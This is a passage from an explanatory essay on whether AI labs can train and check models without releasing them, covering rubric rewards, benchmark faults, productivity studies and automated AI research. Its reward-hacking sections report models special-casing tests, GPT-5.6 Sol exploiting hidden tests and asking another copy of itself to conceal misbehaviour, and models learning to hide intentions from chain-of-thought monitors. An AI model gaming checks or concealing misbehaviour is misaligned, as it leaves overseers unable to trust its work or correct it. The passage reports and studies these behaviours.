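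The model that writes a rubric may not need to be much better than the model in training either. In one HealthBench experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote criteria, without reference answers, for training another model of the same size. The trained model scored 31.9%, against 34.2% when GPT-4o wrote the criteria and 23.9% for unguided marks in the earlier comparison. Recognising a good answer, or listing what one should contain, seems easier than producing one. If that holds for stronger models, a laboratory could use its best model to write criteria for training its successor. But a much stronger judge marked the answers in this experiment, and nobody has published a comparable test with frontier models.

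None of this training requires customers to judge the model's answers. A laboratory can hire physicians to write criteria and lawyers to compare answers, just as it hires raters for an ordinary reward model. The cost depends on how much expert time each new kind of work needs, and the HealthBench results suggest that a few thousand questions can help considerably in a well-documented field.

Fields without reference answers are harder. In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a talk to engineers, Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which sells tools for training models, gives the example of an agent handling a refund. It is hard to specify in advance what handling a refund well means, but often easier to see afterwards what went wrong. He therefore recommends having several models review completed attempts, turning the mistakes they agree on into criteria, and saving human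 judgment for the most important questions, such as what the agent is trying to achieve.

Brown considers records of agents already working for customers a particularly useful source of such attempts, because they show what people ask for and how the agents handle it. A laboratory that follows his advice can train on a reward that no user supplied, but it would have learned what to reward from a product that it or someone else had released.

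## When a model passes the check, is the work done?

Often it isn't, for two reasons. A model can pass by exploiting a weakness in the check, which is reward hacking. It can also pass honestly but leave out something users need because nobody wrote a test for it. Making checks harder to exploit reduces reward hacking but doesn't add the missing tests. Results in real use have lagged behind benchmark scores for both reasons, although AI systems are now improving quickly on one test of paid work.

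### How a fixed check rewards cheating

Suppose the unit tests for the Fibonacci function call it with 0, 1 and 10 and expect 0, 1 and 55. A correct solution calculates the number for any input. A program can also pass by returning 0, 1 and 55 for those three inputs and 0 for everything else, which programmers call special-casing the tests. This program is wrong for every other input, returning 0 for 7 when the answer is 13, but it gets the same reward as the correct solution.

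GRPO rewards an honest solution and one that special-cases the tests equally if both pass. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one is honest, one special-cases the tests and six fail. Both passing attempts get an advantage of +1.73, so the update makes both approaches more probable.

Whether the model learns to solve problems honestly or to special-case the tests depends on how often it does each. On an easy function, honest solutions are already common. But suppose that on a hard problem the model finds an honest solution on 1% of attempts and special-cases the tests on 20%. Training then rewards about 20 cheating attempts for each honest one, so it mostly reinforces cheating. Once every attempt passes, all the advantages are zero and the reward no longer pushes the model towards an honest solution. Reward hacking is therefore most likely on problems at the edge of a model's ability,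 which are also the most useful for training.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

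METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test setup or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

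| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Changing how cheating is counted can move the estimate this far if success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the model's success rate by 10 percentage points. If counting cheating as success adds 30 points at every length, that offsets three doublings, so the task length at which the model succeeds half the time becomes eight times longer. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why that range runs to 11,400 hours.

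Each method also has its own bias. The standard method may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. According to Transformer, the standard estimate puts the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

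Epoch AI used the time horizon, among other measures, to show that progress had sped up since 2024. METR's standard method keeps detected cheating from inflating the time horizon, but undetected cheating still counts as progress.

### Defences against reward hacking

The simplest defence is to improve the check. If the Fibonacci tests draw new inputs at random for every attempt and compare the results with a trusted solution, a program that special-cases three inputs will no longer pass. Developers can also hide the tests, though GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions show that a capable model may find out about them anyway. Neither approach helps much with tasks that have no trusted solution.

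Developers can also have a person or another model read each attempt and give no reward to those that cheat. On hard problems, most of the rewarded attempts may still be cheating. In the example above, a monitor that catches 90% of the cheating misses it on 2% of attempts, twice the rate of honest success, so about two-thirds of the rewarded attempts would be cheating.

Penalising detected cheating deters it more strongly, but also favours methods that the monitor misses. This risk is greatest when the monitor reads the model's chain of thought and its result feeds into the reward, because the model can learn to leave its intentions out of the chain of thought. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, and with monitoring its internal use of the model closely enough to find troubling incidents. In some of these, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to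 conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

These defences catch cheating better than they prevent it. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to detect and report. If later models seem to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models may only have learned to avoid detection. Cursor had a similar experience on a smaller scale when its Composer agent found one way to avoid penalties and later another.

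### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A solution can pass every test without cheating and still be unusable. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how often this happens. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version.

METR paid four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The solutions covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: GPT-5 and four versions of Claude. All but 31 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers reviewed them much as they would real contributions, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They did not count missing tests against a solution, which favoured the AI solutions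 because the agents had not been told to write any.

Reviewers are also inconsistent, so METR had them review 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests. Across all problems, including those where the AI failed the tests, the average score from the maintainers was about 24 points lower than the average from the automatic grader. Some of the rejected solutions did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

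METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models, so the gap between passing the check and writing acceptable code probably depends partly on what each developer trains for. Developers could narrow that gap without releasing a model by hiring maintainers, as METR did, and turning their objections into rubric criteria.

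### Correct solutions that fail the tests

Automatic checks also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined 138 problems from the benchmark that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82, equal to 16% of the whole benchmark.

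In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that were missing from the task description. One task asked for support for Python's type hints in diagrams, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. Any solution that gave this function another name failed, even if it worked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three bugs.

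A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. But models can sometimes solve a faulty problem because they have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced an option the hidden tests required. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or details of the problems from memory. Epoch AI estimated a lower share of faulty problems, between 5% and 10%.

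OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Engineers found 249 broken tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200. Some tests were too strict, as in the older benchmark. Others were too lax and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers identified lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%.

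The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 points, so at least 10 points came from broken tasks. A high score on such a benchmark therefore includes some false passes, and some of the remaining failures are correct work.

A faulty test does more harm when it is used to train a model than when it is used to evaluate one. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are correct, but only one uses the function name that the hidden tests require. Under GRPO, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so training makes seven correct solutions less likely. Tasks drawn from real code have defects like these, as do the generated environments discussed earlier.

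### More code, but few more releases

Whether software gets finished and used is a test that no grader designed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, combining their public activity with Microsoft's data on their use of AI tools. It compared each programmer who adopted a tool with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread.

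Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised programmers' commits (recorded changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases of finished software by 30%. The gap was widest for interactive agents, which raised lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but people's total use of new apps did not rise.

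The researchers explain this with a model in which the output of each stage of production combines with human effort at the next. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for people's time. A simplified version with equal weights is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $Y$ is finished output, $X$ is the amount of code and $H$ is the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, each relative to its level before AI. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. However much more code AI writes, output can't rise by more than 26%.

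These results don't show that the extra code was bad. Releases would lag even if every line were correct, as long as people still had to decide what to build and review the results. But code quality and review time are probably connected, because reviewers have to read code carefully when they can't rely on the tests. The study also doesn't show whether people ignored the new apps because the apps were poor or because people hadn't found them yet. It leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

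### Paid freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closer to testing whether a customer would accept the work. It uses 240 real projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The freelancers spent a median of 11.5 hours on each project and earned a median of $200. Trained evaluators compare each AI submission with the freelancer's work and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

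The best result in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. One project asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and Fable 5's version still had prongs too crude for a jeweller to accept.

Failed attempts also raise the cost of each acceptable project. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average freelance price of $633. The actual cost was lower because most attempts finished within the budget, but a client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable work.

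The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, which opened the files and inspected them as a client would. After the developers adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, it badly overrated two newer ones:

| Model | Human evaluators accept | AI judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People must therefore have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, and at least 56% of those from Opus 4.8. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its scores could be useful for training, as approximate rewards have been elsewhere. But its errors may favour work that only looks finished. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge could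 spot this only by opening and inspecting the 3D model, which today's agents do poorly.

### Reliability apart from accuracy

An average success rate doesn't show whether users can depend on a model for a particular task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore measure reliability separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their Princeton group includes Kapoor and Narayanan, the two leading normal-technology proponents. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

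One of their measures is outcome consistency:

$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $p_i$ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task $i$. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, so its consistency is 1. The other completes every task in three runs out of five, and its consistency is 0.04. A company could safely give the first agent the six tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the second one did.

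The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Overall reliability improved only slightly over those 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability rose moderately on simulated customer service and hardly at all on more open-ended tasks that involved web browsing and working with files. The newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success and broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. But they were not much more consistent, and on the open-ended tasks they were no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong.

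The consistency result is less damaging than it sounds, because an agent that completes a task in one run out of five gets the same consistency score, 0.36, as one that completes it in four out of five. A model can therefore become far more useful without becoming more consistent. This objection doesn't apply to the agents' failure to recognise their own wrong answers, which matters a great deal if nobody checks the work. The evidence covers only two benchmarks, and the customer-service one had just 26 tasks because the team left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

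In the sharpening experiments described earlier, RL made models much more likely to solve problems like those they had practised. The Princeton results suggest that this kind of reliability doesn't automatically extend to varied work, although they don't isolate the effect of RL.

### Have the gaps narrowed?

Forecasters with short timelines can reply that these gaps are temporary, and that models which write better code will also learn to write code that people accept. Their best evidence is the Remote Labor Index, where the top score rose from 2.5% at its launch in October 2025 to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% with Opus 4.8 and 15.8% with Fable 5, a sixfold increase in about eight months.

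Part of that rise came from a better test setup. The original limit was $30 per project, while the newer models had at least $50, more computing power and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. But Fable 5 still scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with almost the same setup, apart from a larger budget to cover its higher prices. Customers can use the same tools, so the overall rise is still relevant to what they could get from AI.

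The evidence from programming is less favourable to the forecasters. In METR's study, scores from the automatic grader rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance, which suggests the gap was widening. METR calls this weak evidence, because the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best of their time. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality, so developers had already begun to work on what the tests left out.

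Newer tools have also led to more finished software, but they have increased coding much more. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. As a share of the gain in commits, the gain in releases fell from about a quarter to a sixth.

Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index are therefore the clearest sign of a gap closing, but the index covers only some kinds of paid work. The projects come with a written brief and all the necessary files, and the benchmark excludes jobs that require talking to the client or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded.

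## Can AI research itself be practised and checked in a laboratory?

Laboratories can practise and check some parts of AI research, but not the choice of what to study, because there is no quick check on whether a question was worth asking. A program can time a piece of training code or confirm that an agent has reproduced a published result, and AI models have improved very quickly at such work. Even where the check is perfect, many experiments need too much computing power for a model to practise on them thousands of times. A rough public estimate from September 2026 suggests that AI doesn't yet speed up AI research enough for progress to accelerate on its own, though the effect is getting stronger.

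Short-timeline forecasts depend more on transfer from code and mathematics to AI research than on any other kind of transfer. If a model with that training could take over AI research, it would matter less that the training did little to improve its legal or medical advice, because the automated researchers could work on those skills next.

### The forecasters' argument

The fullest statement in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the group behind *AI 2027*. Together with what the laboratories say about their own work, it gives an argument with four premises:

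1. Most AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe most progress as incremental: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again".
2. A laboratory can therefore train models on this work, and use them for it, without customers. The AI Futures Project argues that AI laboratories face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so they can adopt their own latest models at once.
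3. Better AI researchers will find better ways to build AI. These will improve sample efficiency, which is how little practice or data a learner needs to reach a given skill.
4. Models that learn from little data will acquire the remaining skills quickly, including those that are hard to simulate.

The AI Futures Project expected this loop to begin within 2 to 10 years of writing. In the critical essay *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) quotes *AI 2027* as predicting that full automation of coding would lead within a year to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task".

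There is good evidence that laboratories adopt their own models quickly. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

It is less certain that AI which can do research would also learn other skills quickly. The AI Futures Project's main example is driving. It argues that because a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, two decades of work on self-driving cars shows how inefficiently AI has learned, and sets no limit on how fast it could learn. The example shows that fast learning is possible, but not that automated researchers would discover how to do it. A teenager also starts with many years' experience of seeing and moving around. The group also suggests that a more efficient learner might extract knowledge of society from the few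 hundred million conversations that ChatGPT has each day. Those conversations exist only because OpenAI released a product, although a laboratory could keep learning from old ones without releasing anything new.

The sharp acceleration that the *AI 2027* team expects depends on fully automating AI research. In their joint essay in Asterisk, both camps agree that if AI automates only one part of research, another part will become the bottleneck, so progress will speed up but not dramatically.

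### Which research tasks have a check?

Research tasks differ greatly in how soon, and how reliably, anyone can tell whether the work was good:

| Research task | Possible check | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code faster | A timer and correctness tests | A gain on one small program may not carry over to real training |
| Reproducing a published result | The numbers in the paper | It doesn't show whether the result matters |
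| Raising the score on a set problem | The score | The winning method may fail on larger models |
| Choosing the next step in an investigation | A judge who knows how the investigation ended | The judge can't see where the untried step would have led |
| Choosing a question worth asking | Whether later work builds on the answer | It takes months or years |

Progress has been fastest on tasks where success is measured by running time. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

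This task suits reinforcement learning well because every small improvement raises the score and each attempt needs few resources. Favaro and Clark warn that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, so a 52-fold speed-up here doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. Comparing models with each other, and with a person on the same task, is more informative.

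Reproduction is also easy to check. CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, tests whether a model can get the same results as a published study by running the researchers' code on their data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Neither test requires the model to come up with a new idea.

A more demanding test gave agents a goal but no method. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest reference score was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the highest was what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap that a method closes:

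$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. The agents worked about ten times as many hours as the two people, assuming 40-hour weeks, but they proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

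However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring method, which turned an open question into something close to a verifiable task. An automated laboratory would have to choose problems and write scoring methods itself.

Anthropic has tried to measure Claude models' judgement using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a detour. It gave the models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

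These moments favour the model, because Anthropic picked ones where the researcher had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, its suggestions would be better than the researchers' more than half the time only if the researchers went wrong at over two-thirds of such moments. The improvement between models is evidence that their judgement is getting better, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than the people they work with.

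The evidence on how well AI chooses research questions is mixed and mostly indirect. Favaro and Clark write that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about goals, in both engineering and research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies including one in which people rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another in which AI systems were weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out. It also reports that leading models beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

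Favaro and Clark reply that progress may not need much research taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most of the work in between is the kind that Claude does well. They also suggest that taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. That is possible, but taste would be harder to train in a laboratory, since feedback on a single choice of research question might take a year to arrive.

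### How much of the work AI does now

Anthropic has also tried to measure AI involvement across its research as a whole. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from none to fully autonomous work. At the "collaborates" level, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the "leads" level, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

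According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The resulting index covers real work, which benchmarks don't, but its weakness is that a Claude model did the grading and Anthropic published the result.

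The share of research tasks that AI does also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did a fraction $f$ of research in no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go at most $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. The limit is about 1.35 times at 26%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, which is why the last human tasks matter so much. This calculation, known in computing as Amdahl's law, assumes that tasks take equal time and ignores any speed-up in work where AI only collaborates, so it is an illustration, not an estimate for Anthropic. The company has already met one such limit, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

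OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI's agents now put in about 3.1 workdays for each human workday. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (eWeek) points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

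Staff estimates of the overall gain are higher than the evidence supports. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample and the breadth and framing of its questions. METR's own survey of technical workers in early 2026 produced estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, which are also self-reported.

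In the same review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it. Under Amdahl's law, research that is 90% automated could in principle go several times faster. The shared view in the Asterisk essay, that partial automation brings no dramatic acceleration, depends on people remaining essential to a fairly large share of the work.

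### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, offer a way to connect these measurements to forecasts. They ask when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. In a simplified notation, their condition is

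$$r \times u \times s > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when training a model to a given level takes less computing. The proportional increase in research effort from a model one point higher on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined index of capability, is written $u$, and $s$ is defined so that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by about $s/100$ points.

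They estimate $r$ from growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so $r$ is about $\ln 3 / \ln 3$, or 1. At that value, new ideas get harder to find, and research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep up the same pace. They take $s$ to be about 6.5, based on how the ECI has risen with training compute. The condition then holds if $u$ is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to add more than about 15% to research effort.

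Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster, and one had found that it slowed them down. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, the gain is $4^{1/16}$, or about 1.09 times per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they note that research effort should rise by less than staff productivity because much of that effort consists of computing power. A gain of 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold increase over those 16 points.

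The result is more sensitive to the return to research than to the staff surveys. Published estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about 1.5 to 10 times, depending partly on the size of the models and on how much of the training process they include. Keeping the other values the same, the threshold changes as follows:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research $r$ | Gain needed per ECI point |
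|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 14% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the fourfold staff figure would be just enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain, or about 4% per point, would not. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

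The average over 16 points may also be lower than the recent rate. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9% per point, but the recent rate would be about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising in roughly this way, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

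Capability trends don't yet show a clear effect from AI help with research. Earlier in 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. The ECI has also roughly followed its earlier trend in 2026. But most of the increase in Anthropic's automation index came after February, and models trained with much more AI help may only now be appearing.

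Progress can also be fast without crossing this threshold, because laboratories keep adding computing power. In a fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues include the money that pays for it. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which improve the AI further. This second loop makes acceleration easier to reach, but it depends on money from customers, or from investors who expect customers. If research automation could sustain acceleration only with the help of this loop, acceleration would depend on deployment.

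### Experiments need computing power

Some experiments are expensive even when their results can be checked reliably. Suppose a laboratory trained a model to design better RL recipes and graded each design by running it at the scale of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The R1-Zero run cost about $202,000, so one update on one problem, using a single GRPO group of 16 attempts, would cost about $3.2 million. The laboratory would have to train the model on smaller, cheaper experiments instead and hope that the results held at full scale.

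That hope is often unreliable. The study behind the two lowest estimates in the table above found that pretraining methods improved faster for the largest models than for small ones, so the most valuable improvements may not show up in cheap tests. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the methods and $T$ is the computing power for training. If $T$ stays at 10, improving $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and any further improvement in methods adds nothing until the laboratory has more computing power. They don't claim that AI development works like this. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models simply because they were building larger and larger ones.

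Experiments already take most of the computing that laboratories use for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of released models. If AI agents multiplied the number of good ideas without adding computing power, there would be more ideas to test on the same machines.

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* replies to this objection that many improvements after pretraining come mainly from clever people thinking of new ways to get more from existing systems. Abundant AI labour could greatly speed up these improvements, even without more computing for experiments. The size of this effect is unknown. Attempts to measure how well extra labour can replace experimental computing have been inconclusive, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could measure this by randomly giving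 teams different amounts of each.

Speeding up one part of the process also has a limited effect on the whole. If two training stages each use half the computing, making one 52 times more efficient makes training as a whole less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce "growth spurts" of this kind, with the biggest gains in work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run faster. Designing new model architectures, which takes a lot of resources to check, would probably benefit less.

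### When the score stands in for the skill

An automated researcher also has to measure whether the next model is better, and it can only use the tests it has. Reed argues that a laboratory cut off from the world would raise its models' benchmark scores while their real abilities fell behind. His example is the gap between code that passes tests and code that can be merged, and he expects this gap to be wider in fields where nobody in the laboratory can recognise good work.

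Cunningham and colleagues similarly separate narrow capability, which helps with AI research, from broad capability, which matters to the economy. In their model, self-sustaining acceleration depends on narrow but not broad capability. A laboratory could therefore achieve it with AI that kept getting better at optimising algorithms, mathematics and software while its value in other work rose much more slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across all kinds of work. But they also suggest that the gains could spread, because a narrow system optimising for benchmark scores might discover a highly sample-efficient way of learning that would help in every domain.

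Sample efficiency is also the forecasters' answer to Reed, and a laboratory can partly test it. Researchers could leave a subject out of a model's training, then count how many examples the model needs to learn it. A better learning method would need fewer, and the test requires no users. Reed doubts that such tests would lead researchers to a truly general learner without a varied set of real problems. He argues that most past gains in capability per unit of computing came from better data, not better algorithms. But some of that data consists of RL environments, which AI models already help to build, so this history doesn't show that automated researchers would get stuck. Reed also claims that for much important work the data doesn't exist until someone does the work in the world, and better sample efficiency wouldn't solve that problem.

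## Does consequential work need feedback from the field?

Some consequential work needs feedback from the field because its results can't be checked anywhere else. Nobody can find out whether a new drug helps patients without giving it to them, however capable the AI that designed it. But AI laboratories can check a good deal of other important work themselves, and needing feedback from the field doesn't always slow progress or require a laboratory to release its model. Normal-technology proponents and short-timeline forecasters disagree mainly about how much work needs testing in the field, as drugs do, and how little real-world experience an AI that learns more efficiently would need.

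### Why chess took hours and driving took decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, begins its case by contrasting AlphaZero's few hours of self-play with the two decades spent on self-driving cars. The rules of chess fit in a program, so AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers allowed, and a lost game did no harm. Safety limited how much developers of self-driving cars could expand their driving from one round to the next.

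A limit of this kind can add years to development. Suppose a driving system needs a billion miles of experience and its first round of testing covers 1,000 miles. If each round can be 1,000 times larger than the last, the system needs two more rounds. If safety allows each round only to double, it needs 20 more, which at one round a year would take 18 years longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to work where mistakes are less dangerous. An agent that books travel or answers customers can still do enough damage that developers can't let it learn by trial and error on real people. Organisations also depend on unwritten knowledge, which a model can't learn by reading. The learning loop would therefore have to run in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Privacy rules and companies' reluctance to share data would limit how much of this learning could happen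 in parallel.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that new knowledge in science and social science often requires experiments on people or organisations, such as trials of drugs or economic policies. They think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up these experiments quickly, because of their social costs.

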